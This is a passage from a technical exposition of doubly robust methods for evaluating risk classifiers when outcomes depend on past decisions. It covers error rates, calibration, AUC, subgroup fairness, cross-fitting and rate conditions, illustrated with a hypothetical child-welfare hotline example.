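The usual measures of a classifier combine averages that involve Y⁰. Among cases with the same X, the pseudo-outcome φ has the same average as Y⁰ if either nuisance function is correct, so Coston and colleagues replace Y⁰ with φ in each measure.

### From the counterfactual TPR to the records

The first task is to express the counterfactual TPR in quantities that the records contain:

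P(Ŷ = 1 | Y⁰ = 1)

= P(Ŷ = 1, Y⁰ = 1) / P(Y⁰ = 1)  (definition of conditional probability)

= E[Ŷ·Y⁰] / E[Y⁰]  (both variables are 0 or 1)

= E[ E[Ŷ·Y⁰ | X] ] / E[ E[Y⁰ | X] ]  (average within each X, then over X)

= E[ Ŷ·E[Y⁰ | X] ] / E[ E[Y⁰ | X] ]  (Ŷ is constant once X is fixed)

= E[ Ŷ·E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0] ] / E[ E[Y⁰ | X, T = 0] ]  (exchangeability)

= E[ Ŷ·E[Y | X, T = 0] ] / E[ E[Y | X, T = 0] ]  (consistency)

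= E[Ŷ·μ₀(X)] / E[μ₀(X)]

In the hotline example, the numerator is 0.3 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.27 and the denominator is 0.31, which gives 0.871. The FPR is estimated the same way, with 1 − Y⁰ in place of Y⁰. Precision and calibration are simpler to estimate because they condition on quantities the evaluator observes.

The estimators replace μ₀ with φ and the expectations with sums over the n test cases:

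- TPR = Σ Ŷφ / Σ φ
- FPR = Σ Ŷ(1 − φ) / Σ (1 − φ)
- Precision = Σ Ŷφ / Σ Ŷ
- Calibration in the score bin from r₁ to r₂ = the average of φ over cases with r₁ ≤ ŝ ≤ r₂

*Doubly Robust Counterfactual Classification* (Kim, Kennedy and Zubizarreta, 2023) gives the theory behind the substitution. For any fixed function h of X, the uncentred influence function of E[μ₀(X)h(X)] is φ·h(X), so averaging φ·h(X) gives the efficient estimate. Setting h to Ŷ gives the numerator of the TPR, and setting it to 1 inside a score bin and 0 outside gives calibration. The bias formula also carries over, and for the TPR's numerator it is E[Ŷ(π̂ − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)]. Errors in π̂ and μ̂₀ on unflagged calls therefore don't affect the numerator, though they still affect the denominator.

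### Why the error rates are ratios of two estimates

With fully observed outcomes, the evaluator can compute the TPR by counting the bad outcomes and finding the share that the classifier flagged. When outcomes depend on past decisions, the evaluator doesn't know which cases have Y⁰ = 1, or how many do, and so must estimate both the numerator and the denominator of the TPR. The same is true of the FPR. Precision requires estimating only the numerator, because the denominator is the number of flagged cases, which the evaluator can count.

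The ratio is also doubly robust in large samples, because its numerator and denominator each converge to the right value if either model is right. *Interpretable meta-analysis of model or marker performance* (2024) proves this for sensitivity, the medical name for the TPR, in a target population. In a finite sample the ratio is not exactly unbiased, and it is unstable when the outcome is rare. If only five families in 1,000 would come back without an investigation, one observed return with a weight of 5 adds about as much to the denominator as all five expected returns together.

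In the following table, the group columns give the sum of φ, the estimated number of re-referrals if nobody had investigated. As before, the wrong outcome model predicts 0.2 for everyone, and the wrong propensity is 0.5 for everyone.

| Outcome model | Propensity | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | TPR | FPR | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 40 | 90 | 180 | 0.871 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
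| Wrong | Right | 40 | 90 | 180 | 0.871 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
| Right | Wrong | 40 | 90 | 180 | 0.871 | 0.478 | 0.45 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 90 | 108 | 0.925 | 0.511 | 0.33 |

The second row shows how much the correction changes the estimates. A plug-in built on the constant 0.2 would give a TPR and an FPR of 0.6, because the classifier flags 60% of calls and the constant is the same for every call. Adding the weighted residuals corrects both rates to their exact values.

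With both models wrong, the estimated number of re-referrals drops from 310 to 214. Precision falls by more than a quarter because its denominator stays at 600. The TPR rises because the two errors remove 60% of the re-referrals in group 1, which the classifier misses, but only 27% of those in the flagged groups. An evaluator would report that the classifier misses 7.5% of the families who would be re-referred, when it misses 12.9%.

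### Calibration in a score bin

With the calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, each group fills one bin. If either nuisance function is right, the average of φ in each bin equals the score. With both wrong, the averages are 0.04, 0.30 and 0.36, which would make group 3's scores look much too high, as the recorded outcomes did.

Real scores are continuous, and few cases share a value. Narrow bins follow the calibration curve more closely but contain few screened-out cases, and at high scores those cases carry the largest weights. Boyer and colleagues instead fit a smooth curve, using a local regression of the outcome on the score with inverse-propensity weights. The same smoothing can use φ as the outcome.

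### Error rates for each group of people

Mishler and colleagues estimate group-specific rates by restricting both sums to one group:

TPR for group a = Σ 1{A = a}·Ŷφ / Σ 1{A = a}·φ

and likewise for the FPR. Here A is a characteristic such as race or sex, and 1{A = a} equals 1 for members of group a and 0 for everyone else.

Suppose that the 1,000 hotline calls come equally from two districts. The north has 200, 100 and 200 calls of types 1, 2 and 3, and the south has 200, 200 and 100. Workers treat each type of call the same way in both districts. Judged on recorded outcomes, the classifier has identical error rates in the two districts, with a TPR of 60/78 = 0.769 and an FPR of 240/422 = 0.569. The estimates from φ differ:

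| District | Sum of φ | Sum of φ among flagged calls | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| North | 170 | 150 | 0.882 | 0.455 |
| South | 140 | 120 | 0.857 | 0.500 |

A family in the south that would have been fine without an investigation is more likely to get a false alarm than such a family in the north. This difference is hidden in the recorded outcomes because investigations prevented more re-referrals in the north, where more of the calls were type 3.

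In small groups, a few large values of φ can dominate the sums and push an estimated error rate below zero. Suppose a group includes ten flagged type 3 calls, of which workers would screen out two on average. By chance they screen out three, and all three families are re-referred. The seven investigated calls contribute 0.6 each and the three screened-out calls contribute 2.6 each, so φ adds up to 12 re-referrals from ten calls. If the rest of the group is ten unflagged type 1 calls, eight of them screened out with no re-referral, their φ values add up to zero. The estimated FPR is then −2/8 = −0.25.

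*Counterfactual fairness for small subgroups* (2023) takes up this problem for groups defined by several characteristics at once. It rewrites each group's error rate as the overall error rate multiplied by a ratio of probabilities. Bayes' rule gives an expression of this kind:

FPR for group a = overall FPR × P(A = a | Ŷ = 1, Y⁰ = 0) / P(A = a | Y⁰ = 0)

The overall rate uses every case, so its estimate varies less. The method needs an additional assumption, but violating it did little harm in the paper's simulations.

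### Squared error and other losses

Many evaluators want a single number for the size of a model's errors. For a loss L(Y⁰, ŝ), such as the squared error (Y⁰ − ŝ)², Boyer and colleagues use the doubly robust formula with the loss as the outcome. The outcome model now predicts the loss. It is a function ĥ(X) that estimates the average of L(Y, ŝ) among T = 0 cases with covariates X, and the estimate is

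(1/n) Σ [ ĥ(X) + (1 − T)(L(Y, ŝ) − ĥ(X)) / (1 − π̂(X)) ]

This is a plain average, so there is no estimated denominator. It is consistent if either ĥ or π̂ is right.

Boyer and colleagues expand the square and find that, for a binary outcome, the evaluator can use the outcome model μ₀ instead of modeling the squared difference directly, which is awkward. Since Y² = Y when Y is 0 or 1, the expected loss at X is ŝ² + μ₀(X)(1 − 2ŝ), and the evaluator averages ŝ² + φ(1 − 2ŝ). Any other loss on a binary outcome is also linear in Y⁰. Kim and colleagues use this for cross-entropy, −[φ log ŝ + (1 − φ) log(1 − ŝ)], and Mishler and colleagues use it for a weighted error in which the user sets the weights on false positives and false negatives.

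The choice of outcome can change which model wins. In the hotline data, compare the calibrated scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6 with a model that gives everyone 0.2:

| Squared error against | Calibrated scores | 0.2 for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Recorded outcomes | 0.180 | 0.134 |
| φ (either nuisance function right) | 0.171 | 0.226 |

A developer who picked models by their error on recorded outcomes would choose the one that cannot tell calls apart. Boyer and colleagues found the same reversal in a simulation where treatment lowered the outcome. On the observed outcomes, a model fitted to all records had an average squared error of 2.9, and a model weighted to predict untreated outcomes had an error of 5.5. On the true untreated outcomes, their errors were 3.6 and 1.0, and the inverse-propensity estimate recovered both figures. Boyer and colleagues conclude that developers should also use the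 counterfactual measure when they tune a model or choose among candidates.

If the outcome is a quantity, such as days in care, the square no longer simplifies, and each candidate model needs its own regression for the loss. All the candidates use the same propensity model.

### AUC as a sum over pairs

The area under the ROC curve (AUC) is the chance that a randomly chosen case with a bad outcome has a higher score than a randomly chosen case with a good one. It involves two cases at a time. If all the Y⁰ were visible, the evaluator would take every pair with Y⁰ᵢ = 1 and Y⁰ⱼ = 0 and find the share in which ŝᵢ > ŝⱼ. Multiplying Y⁰ᵢ by 1 − Y⁰ⱼ picks out exactly those pairs, so the doubly robust version weights each pair by φᵢ(1 − φⱼ):

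AUC = Σ φᵢ(1 − φⱼ)·1{ŝᵢ > ŝⱼ} / Σ φᵢ(1 − φⱼ), with both sums over i ≠ j

Tied scores count as half. For two independent cases, the average of φᵢ(1 − φⱼ) given their covariates is the product of the separate averages of φᵢ and 1 − φⱼ. If either nuisance function is correct, that product is μ₀(Xᵢ)(1 − μ₀(Xⱼ)), the probability that Yᵢ⁰ = 1 and Yⱼ⁰ = 0. The restriction i ≠ j is needed because a case paired with itself should contribute zero. Y⁰(1 − Y⁰) is always zero, but φ(1 − φ) is −4.16 for a screened-out group 3 call whose family came back.

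With scores of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the AUC in the example is 0.759. The estimate is 0.600 from recorded outcomes, 0.732 from the T = 0 cases alone, and 0.723 from the doubly robust method with both models wrong. Plotting the TPR against the FPR at every cut-off and measuring the area gives the same number. The evaluator computes φ once because it does not depend on the cut-off. The estimated curve can dip because flagging a case with a negative φ lowers the estimated TPR.

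Boyer and colleagues give plug-in and inverse-propensity versions of the counterfactual AUC. They leave the derivation of a doubly robust version to future work but include one in their simulations. The true AUC in the simulations was 0.784, and scoring against observed outcomes gave 0.742. When the propensity model omitted a necessary squared term, the inverse-propensity estimate averaged 0.762 and the doubly robust estimate averaged 0.782.

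*Debiased Machine Learning U-statistics* (2022) gives a general theory for averages over pairs. Its estimator predicts the value for each pair, then corrects the prediction using pairs in which both outcomes are visible, weighted by the product of the two inverse probabilities. For two group 3 calls, that weight is 25. The version with φᵢ(1 − φⱼ) also uses pairs with one visible outcome, and the single residual from a group 3 call has a weight of 5. The two versions give similar estimates in large samples, but the product of weights makes the first more variable in small ones.

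### When the evaluated model is also the outcome model

An agency that has trained a model to predict Y⁰ saves work by reusing it as the outcome model, but the evaluator then grades it by the model's own predictions.

For the model that gives every call a score of 0.2, the plug-in estimate of the bad-outcome rate is also 0.2, so the scores look perfectly calibrated. The doubly robust estimate is 0.31 with the correct propensity. It falls to 0.214 if the propensity is set to 0.5 for everyone, and the evaluator would then conclude that the scores are only slightly too low.

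Plug-in estimates that use a classifier's own scores as the outcome model favor overconfident classifiers most. Suppose the scores are 0.05, 0.5 and 0.9 instead of 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and the classifier still flags groups 2 and 3. The plug-in estimate then gives a TPR of 0.955, an FPR of 0.321 and a precision of 0.70. Scores of 0, 1 and 1 would make all three estimates perfect. The doubly robust estimate recovers the true values of 0.871, 0.478 and 0.45 when the propensity is correct, whatever the scores. With the propensity of 0.5, its precision is still too high at 0.54.

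Coston and colleagues write ŝ for the evaluated model and ŝ₀ for the outcome model. But their ŝ₀ is also the score of the counterfactual model that they compare with a conventional one, so when they evaluate the counterfactual model, ŝ and ŝ₀ are the same unless someone fits ŝ₀ again. If the estimated propensity is wrong, the comparison then tends to favour the model that supplied the outcome predictions. The remedy is to fit a separate outcome model on other data, preferably with more covariates and a different learner, and use it to evaluate every candidate.

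### Covariates for evaluation and for deployment

The derivation of the TPR took Ŷ outside the inner average, which is valid only if X determines Ŷ. This step fails if the classifier reads the caller's free-text account but X contains only the call type.

Suppose the classifier flags all of group 3 and, based on the text, half of group 2. Without an investigation, half of the 150 families it flags in group 2 would be re-referred, compared with 10% of the 150 it does not flag, so the group's rate is still 0.3. The true TPR is (180 + 75)/310 = 0.823. An outcome model based on call type predicts 0.3 for all 300 calls, the correct average for that type. The plug-in estimate therefore includes 45 re-referrals from the flagged half instead of 75, which gives a TPR of 0.726. If workers ignored the text when they chose which calls to investigate, using the right propensity would correct the estimate,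 but using a wrong one would not, even though the outcome model is exactly right given X.

The error is larger if the workers also read the text. If they investigated 80% of the flagged half and 20% of the other half, the screened-out group 2 calls would include 30 flagged calls with 15 re-referrals and 120 unflagged calls with 12. The re-referral rate among these calls would be 27/150 = 0.18 instead of 0.3, and reweighting by call type would not change that rate.

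Both problems disappear if the evaluator adds the classifier's output to the covariates of both nuisance functions. In the example, the estimated rates for screened-out calls are then correct, at 0.5 for flagged calls and 0.1 for unflagged ones. Adding the label is enough for error rates at one cut-off, but calibration and AUC need the score. Mishler and colleagues include the classifier's prediction, S, by default, using μ₀(A, X, S) and π(A, X, S). They add that when decision-makers rely heavily on the prediction, including it makes exchangeability more believable, even with few other covariates.

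The evaluation can still use facts that the deployed model must not use or cannot get in time. *Counterfactual Predictions under Runtime Confounding*, by Coston, Kennedy and Chouldechova, studies this situation on the Allegheny hotline. The county left the content of the call out of the model, partly because its software could not process speech in real time and partly because it wanted to keep the immediate danger described by the caller separate from the long-term risk that the score measures. The researchers also wanted to keep race out of the model. Both the allegations and race may have influenced workers' decisions, so the researchers included them in the nuisance functions. They then estimated the squared error of models that used only the county's administrative records.

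Leaving those facts out of the evaluation because the model is not allowed to use them would bring the confounding back. An agency therefore needs permission to hold and analyse sensitive fields for testing, even when the law bars their use in the score.

### Inverse-propensity weighting or the doubly robust estimate

Some evaluators prefer plain IPW. To estimate the FPR, they divide the weighted number of flagged T = 0 cases with Y = 0 by the weighted number of all T = 0 cases with Y = 0. Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson (2023), in *An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction*, use this as their main method for auditing clinical risk models across combinations of characteristics such as age and race. They argue that practitioners have to specify only one model and can reuse it for other predictions and outcomes. More importantly, in many clinical settings "practitioners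 have much more information about the true propensity score model", because doctors choose treatments based on well-known combinations of variables, while outcomes result from complex biology. Wastvedt et al. add that if the outcome model is wrong, the doubly robust estimate depends on the propensity model just as IPW does.

They also object that the doubly robust FPR can fall outside the range from 0 to 1. The IPW version cannot, because all its terms are positive and its numerator is part of its denominator. For the group of 20 calls whose doubly robust FPR estimate is −0.25, IPW gives 0, because all three flagged families with observed outcomes came back. That value is possible, but it rests on the same three families.

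Coston and colleagues reply that, in general, nobody can know whether a model of real decisions is correctly specified. Even if we know which variables doctors look at, we may not know how they combine them. In Wastvedt and colleagues' own simulation, a propensity model built on transformed versions of the right variables gave biased error rates for the groups. The bias happened to cancel in their summary measures, but they warn that it generally will not.

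Flexible learners do not solve this problem for IPW, because IPW has no outcome model to reduce the effect of errors in the estimated propensity. Wastvedt and colleagues caution that their ensemble of learners improves performance in practice but does not meet the theoretical conditions for IPW.

Reusing one propensity model saves less work than it seems to, because the model includes the prediction S, so a new classifier that reads fields outside X needs a new propensity model. Reuse does save work for an evaluator who studies one classifier against many outcomes, since the doubly robust method needs a new outcome model for each outcome.

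The doubly robust estimate can vary more than IPW when the outcome model is wrong. In simulations by Boyer and colleagues, the standard deviation of the estimated squared error was 12% lower for the doubly robust estimate than for IPW when both models were right. It was 21% higher when the outcome model was wrong, though neither estimate was noticeably biased in that case. When the propensity model was wrong, IPW overstated the squared error by 4.7% and the doubly robust estimate by 0.2%. Boyer and colleagues suggest weighting when much is known about how treatment was assigned, or when the outcome is so rare that an outcome model would have few events to learn from.

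In a supplement, Wastvedt and colleagues give a doubly robust variant that can avoid impossible values. They fit the outcome model to the T = 0 cases by weighted least squares, using the inverse-propensity weights, and then use only its predictions. If the regression has a separate intercept for the flagged and the unflagged cases in each group, its predictions already include the correction for each of those cells. Using the same regression for the numerator and the denominator keeps the error rate between 0 and 1, provided the predictions stay in that range. The weights matter as much as before, and a cell with three screened-out calls still provides only three outcomes.

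## Sample splitting and the n^(1/4) rate condition

The proof of double robustness treated μ̂₀ and π̂ as fixed functions estimated from other data. Most evaluators have only one set of records, which they must use to fit the nuisance functions, compute the estimate and compute its standard error. They also tend to use flexible learners, such as random forests, which converge to the truth more slowly than a correctly specified regression. A confidence interval around the estimate is valid only if the errors from reusing the data and from slow convergence are both small compared with the standard error.

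### Three parts of the error

Let φ be the pseudo-outcome built from the true nuisance functions and φ̂ the version built from the fitted ones. The error of the doubly robust estimate is the sum of three parts:

(1/n) Σ φ̂ᵢ − E[Y⁰]

= [(1/n) Σ φᵢ − E[φ]]  (sampling error)

+ [(1/n) Σ (φ̂ᵢ − φᵢ) − E[φ̂ − φ]]  (reuse error)

+ E[φ̂ − φ]  (product bias)

Here E averages over new cases while the fitted functions stay fixed. Mishler and colleagues base their convergence proofs on this split.

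Sampling error would remain even if the evaluator knew the true nuisance functions. As with any ordinary average, its size is the standard deviation of φ divided by √n. In the hotline example, φ has a standard deviation of 0.76, so 10,000 calls of the same three types would give a standard error of 0.0076. Reuse error arises when the evaluator averages over the same cases used to train the nuisance functions. Product bias is the quantity E[(π̂ − π)(μ₀ − μ̂₀)/(1 − π̂)] from the proof of double robustness.

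The same three parts appear in the numerator and the denominator of an error rate. The error of an estimated TPR is roughly the numerator's error minus the TPR times the denominator's error, all divided by E[Y⁰]. In the example, dividing by E[Y⁰] multiplies errors by about 3.

### Why the nuisance functions need separate data

Suppose the outcome learner memorises its training cases, so it returns the recorded outcome for any call it was trained on and predicts 0.2 for any other. An evaluator who trains it on the 530 screened-out calls and then applies it to all 1,000 gets perfect predictions for those 530. Every residual is zero, so the correction is zero even with the right propensities, and the estimate equals the plug-in estimate, (113 + 470 × 0.2)/1,000 = 0.207.

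If the evaluator trains the same learner on a different set of calls, the learner predicts 0.2 for all 1,000. The residuals then reflect its actual prediction errors, and the correction brings the estimate back to 0.31, as it did for the constant model. The whole gap of 0.103 therefore comes from using the same calls for training and evaluation. Real learners memorise less than this, but a forest of deep trees still pulls its prediction for each training case towards that case's own outcome, so the residuals are too small and correct too little.

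Fitting φ̂ on separate data solves the problem. Given the fitting data, φ̂ − φ is a fixed function, so the reuse error is an average of n independent terms with mean zero. Its standard deviation is at most ‖φ̂ − φ‖/√n, where ‖f‖ = √E[f²] is the root-mean-square size of a function. With 10,000 cases and ‖φ̂ − φ‖ = 0.2, this bound is 0.002. As the sample grows, ‖φ̂ − φ‖ shrinks, so the reuse error becomes negligible next to the sampling error, regardless of how fast the learners improve or how complicated they are.

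The older approach requires the fitted functions to belong to a Donsker class, a set of functions simple enough that their sample averages all approach the population averages together, at the root-n rate. The reuse error then vanishes without splitting. Logistic regression with a small, fixed number of covariates meets this requirement, as do functions whose number of derivatives exceeds half the number of covariates. Forests whose trees deepen as the data grow, and large neural networks, generally do not. Mishler and colleagues mention this option but prefer to avoid the assumption. It would be hard to defend on the Allegheny records, which have over 1,000 features for some 30,000 calls.

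### Cross-fitting

Holding out half the data has a price. If only 5,000 of 10,000 calls enter the average, the standard error in the example rises from 0.0076 to 0.0107. Cross-fitting avoids the loss:

1. Divide the cases at random into K folds, keeping calls about the same family together.
2. For each fold, fit μ̂₀ and π̂ on the other K − 1 folds.
3. Use those functions to compute φ̂ for the cases in the held-out fold.
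4. Average φ̂ over all n cases.

Each case enters the average once, and its φ̂ comes from nuisance functions fitted without it. The average therefore has the sampling error of the full sample, but the nuisance functions are fitted on fewer cases. With two folds, a nuisance error that shrinks as n^(−1/4) is 19% larger than it would be with all the data, and the product of two such errors is 41% larger. With five folds, the increases are 6% and 12%, which is a reason to use more than two folds.

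Cross-fitting only guards against overfitting in the nuisance estimates. The classifier being evaluated must also have been trained on separate data, or its own overfitting will make its error rates look too low.

Chernozhukov and colleagues gave this approach its usual name, double machine learning, in 2018. It combines cross-fitting with a Neyman-orthogonal score, a formula whose average does not change, to first order, when the nuisance functions deviate slightly from the truth. The pseudo-outcome φ has this property because its bias contains no term with only one model's error. *Sharp Structure-Agnostic Minimax Risk for Partial Linear Models* (Hu and Simchi-Levi, 2026) traces the principle to work Jerzy Neyman published in 1959.

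### How large the product bias can be

Splitting does nothing about the product bias, which depends on how accurate the two functions are. If 1 − π̂ never falls below some γ > 0, the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality gives

|product bias| ≤ (1/γ) · ‖π̂ − π‖ · ‖μ̂₀ − μ₀‖

In the hotline example, the two wrong models assign everyone a propensity of 0.5 and a prediction of 0.2. Their root-mean-square errors are 0.25 and 0.23, and γ is 0.5, so the bound on the bias is 0.118. The actual bias was 0.096 in absolute value.

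Both errors are averages over all cases, including types of call that rarely appear in the data used to fit the outcome model. The factor 1/γ also matters in practice, although convergence rates omit it. It is 40 when propensities can be as high as 0.975, as Mishler and colleagues allow in their simulations.

The next table omits that factor and compares the product with n^(−1/2), the order of the standard error, when both functions have errors of the same order. At n = 10,000, n^(−1/2) is 0.01.

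| Error of each function | Its size at n = 10,000 | Product at n = 10,000 | Product ÷ n^(−1/2) at n = 10,000 | Product ÷ n^(−1/2) at n = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| n^(−1/3) | 0.046 | 0.002 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| n^(−1/4) | 0.100 | 0.010 | 1 | 1 |
| n^(−1/5) | 0.158 | 0.025 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

The evaluator can ignore the bias if both nuisance estimates converge at n^(−1/3). At n^(−1/5), the bias shrinks more slowly than the standard error, so the confidence interval covers the true value less often as the sample grows. Going from 10,000 to a million cases cuts the bias from 0.025 to 0.004 and the standard error from 0.01 to 0.001, so the ratio of bias to standard error rises from 2.5 to 4.

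### Root-n consistency and intervals centred on the truth

The middle row is the borderline case, where O(n^(−1/2)) and o(n^(−1/2)) are easy to confuse. An error is O(n^(−1/2)) if it stays within a constant multiple of n^(−1/2), and o(n^(−1/2)) if its ratio to n^(−1/2) goes to zero. Mishler and colleagues show that the estimate is root-n consistent when the product is O(n^(−1/2)), but they assume the stricter o(n^(−1/2)) for their confidence intervals.

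The confidence interval is centred correctly in large samples only if the bias shrinks faster than the standard error. If they shrink equally fast, the estimate still improves at the best possible rate, but the interval stays off-centre by the same number of standard errors however much data the evaluator collects. A nominal 95% interval then covers the truth 92% of the time if the bias is half a standard error, 83% if it is one, and 48% if it is two.

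The n^(1/4) condition requires both errors to shrink faster than n^(−1/4). Because the condition concerns a limit, an estimator can meet it and still have noticeable bias at ordinary sample sizes. For example, errors of order n^(−0.26) meet the condition, but the ratio of their product to n^(−1/2) is, up to a constant, still 0.83 at 10,000 cases and 0.76 at a million.

The condition applies to the product of the two errors, so one estimate can converge more slowly if the other converges faster. For example, if the propensity error is n^(−0.4) and the outcome error is n^(−0.15), then at 10,000 cases they are about 0.025 and 0.25, and their product is about 0.006. If the propensity follows a correctly specified logistic regression, its error is of order n^(−1/2), and the outcome model only has to converge to the truth, at any rate. If the evaluator knows the propensities, the propensity error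 is zero, and so is the product.

Ulichney and Coston give a current version of the condition for evaluating a classifier under selective labels when it will be used on a different population, such as patients at another hospital. They estimate three nuisance functions: a model of the classifier's loss, the probability that a case has a label, and the probability that a case comes from the new population. They require each to have an error of o(n^(−1/4)), which is sufficient but not necessary. The remaining bias contains the product of the loss model's error with each probability's error, but no product of the two probabilities' errors. Both probability models can therefore converge slowly if the loss model converges fast enough, but if the loss model converges slowly, both probability models must converge fast.

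### When learners can reach the rate

For a function of d continuous covariates with s derivatives, the best error that any method can guarantee is of order n^(−s/(2s+d)). This shrinks faster than n^(−1/4) when s > d/2. Mishler and colleagues count the group and the classifier's output among the covariates.

The n^(1/4) rate condition is mild with two covariates, but with ten it requires the nuisance functions to have more than five derivatives. If they have only two derivatives, the estimation error shrinks at the rate n^(−1/7), which is 0.27 at 10,000 cases. The product of two such errors is 0.07, or about seven standard errors.

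With the thousand features of the Allegheny data, smoothness alone can't realistically give the required rate, so the argument needs some other structure, such as sparsity, where only k of the p features matter. A sparse linear model has an error of order √(k log p / n), so the product of two such errors is of order k log p / n, which is below n^(−1/2) when k log p < √n. For 30,000 calls and 1,000 features, k has to be below about 25, ignoring constants. 25 features may determine nearly all of a call worker's decision, but that is a strong assumption.

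An evaluator can't confirm from the records that a learner has reached the rate, because the condition concerns the distance to an unknown function, μ₀. The squared error of an outcome model on new cases is the unavoidable noise plus the squared distance from μ₀. In the hotline example the noise is 0.171, so a model with a root-mean-square distance of 0.1 from μ₀ would have a squared error of 0.181. An evaluator who sees 0.181 can't tell how much of it is noise. The best available guide is to compare several learners on held-out cases, which shows which one is closest to μ₀.

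### A simulation with injected noise

Mishler and colleagues tested the theory by controlling the nuisance errors directly. They added random noise to the true μ₀ and π instead of training learners, and the size of the noise shrank at the n^(−1/4) rate. They added it on the logit scale to keep both functions between 0 and 1. They ran 500 simulations at each of six sample sizes from 100 to 20,000.

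In each run they used the estimates to build an adjusted classifier, which flips some of the original predictions at random so that two groups have similar counterfactual error rates. They measured how much its weighted error exceeded that of the best possible adjustment, and how much the gap between the groups exceeded the permitted limit. They then multiplied each result by √n, so that an error shrinking at the root-n rate would stay level as n grew. The scaled errors of the doubly robust version stayed level, while those of the plug-in version began to grow.

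Random noise is an easy test because, if the noise in μ̂₀ is independent of the noise in π̂, their products are as often positive as negative, and the product bias is far below its bound. Real learners trained on the same covariates can make errors in the same places, for example on a type of call that is rare in the training data.

The intervals did less well than the estimates. In further runs on the same simulated population, Mishler and colleagues computed 95% intervals for eight measures of a fixed classifier at all six sample sizes. Median coverage was 95%, but coverage for the weighted error was only 84% or 85% at 1,000 cases and above, and coverage for one group's FPR fell from 96% at 5,000 cases to 57% at 20,000. They remark that the guarantee is only asymptotic, which would account for poor coverage in small samples. Because coverage was worst at the largest sample size, the results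 suggest a bias that was shrinking more slowly than the standard error.

### A robust estimate without a robust interval

If only one nuisance function is estimated consistently, the doubly robust estimate still converges to the truth, but the usual confidence interval around it may be invalid. The standard estimator generally needs both functions to be consistent for ordinary root-n inference. In *Doubly-robust inference and optimality in structure-agnostic models with smoothness*, Bonvini, Kennedy and colleagues (2024) distinguish doubly robust consistency from doubly robust asymptotic linearity, a stronger property that gives valid intervals even when one function is wrong.

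The problem appears even with simple parametric models. Suppose there are 10,000 hotline calls, the outcome model estimates a separate rate for each call type, and the propensity is wrongly set to 0.5 for every call. The estimate is consistent, but the usual formula, which computes the standard error from the spread of φ̂, gives 0.0058 when the true standard error is 0.0076. A nominal 95% interval therefore covers the truth about 87% of the time.

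The usual formula leaves out the error in the fitted outcome model. In group 3, it uses the wrong propensity and gives each residual a weight of 2. But each residual also affects the group's fitted rate, which enters the predictions for all the group's calls. This adds 3 to the weight, for a total of 5, the weight the correct propensity would have given.

The usual formula can also give too large a value. With a prediction of 0.2 for everyone and a separate estimated propensity for each call type, it gives 0.0088. If both models are right, the extra terms cancel and the formula is correct.

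For parametric models, the sandwich variance accounts for uncertainty in the fitted coefficients by treating the equations that define them and the equation that defines the estimate as one system. It is named for its form, a matrix of variances between an inverse matrix of derivatives and its transpose. The method works because the coefficients of a parametric model converge to fixed values at the root-n rate even if the model is wrong.

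A flexible learner offers no such guarantee. Suppose the propensity is again 0.5 for everyone, and the learner's estimate for group 3 is too low by n^(−1/4). At 10,000 calls that error is 0.1, and the bias formula gives −0.018, or 2.4 standard errors. At a million calls the bias shrinks to −0.0057, but that is 7.5 standard errors, so the confidence interval will almost certainly miss the true value even though the estimate is more accurate.

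Benkeser and colleagues (2017) propose one repair in *Doubly robust nonparametric inference on the average treatment effect*. They add regressions of each model's errors on the other model's predictions. Each extra regression has only one input, however many covariates there are, so it can be accurate even when the original models are not. The method then adjusts both models until the extra regressions no longer predict the errors. The R package drtmle implements it.

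Van der Laan, Luedtke and Carone use a simpler method in *Automatic doubly robust inference for linear functionals via calibrated debiased machine learning*. They apply isotonic regression to the fitted functions, which replaces the predictions with an increasing step function that matches the average outcome at each step. If an outcome model predicted 0.05, 0.2 and 0.4 for the three call types, calibration on the screened-out calls would change these to 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6.

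Both repairs still need the consistent function estimate to converge quickly enough. Citing work by Dukes and colleagues on similar modified procedures, Hu and Simchi-Levi also report that the estimator is nonregular when only one function estimate is consistent, meaning that its distribution can change sharply after a tiny change in the population. A confidence interval may then have the right coverage in the limit for every population but still perform badly for some populations at any given sample size.

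### Limits on any method

*The Fundamental Limits of Structure-Agnostic Functional Estimation* (Balakrishnan, Kennedy and Wasserman, 2023) proves that no estimator can avoid the product of the errors without more information about the nuisance functions. The statistician has fitted versions of the two functions with mean squared errors of at most r and s, and the true functions may be anything within those distances. This matches the situation of an evaluator who uses black-box learners. In the worst case, the mean squared error of any estimator is at least of order r·s + 1/n. The doubly robust type of estimator achieves this rate, while the paper's guarantee for the plug-in is weaker, at r·s + r + s + 1/n.

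They prove the result for the average covariance between decision and outcome given X. *Structure-agnostic Optimality of Doubly Robust Learning for Treatment Effect Estimation* (Jin and Syrgkanis, 2024) proves it for average treatment effects with a binary outcome. A simplified version of their construction shows where the limit comes from.

Suppose an evaluator's learners give π̂ = 0.5 and μ̂₀ = 0.3 for every call, but the covariates actually divide the calls into very many tiny cells of two kinds, scattered at random. In half the cells, workers screen out 40% of calls and the re-referral rate without an investigation is 0.42. In the other half, they screen out 60% and the rate is 0.22. Overall, workers screen out 50% of calls, and the re-referral rate among those calls is 0.4 × 0.42 + 0.6 × 0.22 = 0.30. Both learners therefore seem to fit perfectly, but E[Y⁰] is 0.32.

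To discover this, the evaluator would need several calls from the same cell. If the number of cells is much larger than the square of the sample size, probably no two calls share a cell. The records then look exactly as they would if both learners were right and the answer were 0.30. Each learner has a root-mean-square error of about 0.1, and together these errors produce an undetected error of 0.02 in the answer.

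Jin and Syrgkanis show that the limit holds even if the errors are known to be small at every X, not just on average. It also holds if the outcome under one of the two decisions is known to be zero. The target is then the average of a single potential outcome, so the result covers E[Y⁰] once the labels of the decisions are swapped. The result also covers weighted averages, including the numerator of the TPR, where the weight is Ŷ.

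The construction fails if neighbouring cells must resemble each other, because the evaluator could then pool them and detect the pattern. Higher-order estimators use this kind of knowledge. Balakrishnan and colleagues recall that in the classical problem of estimating the integral of a squared density, such methods reach the root-n rate when the smoothness exceeds d/4, whereas the standard correction needs d/2. But these methods depend on the assumed smoothness, which nobody can state with confidence for a random forest on child-welfare records.

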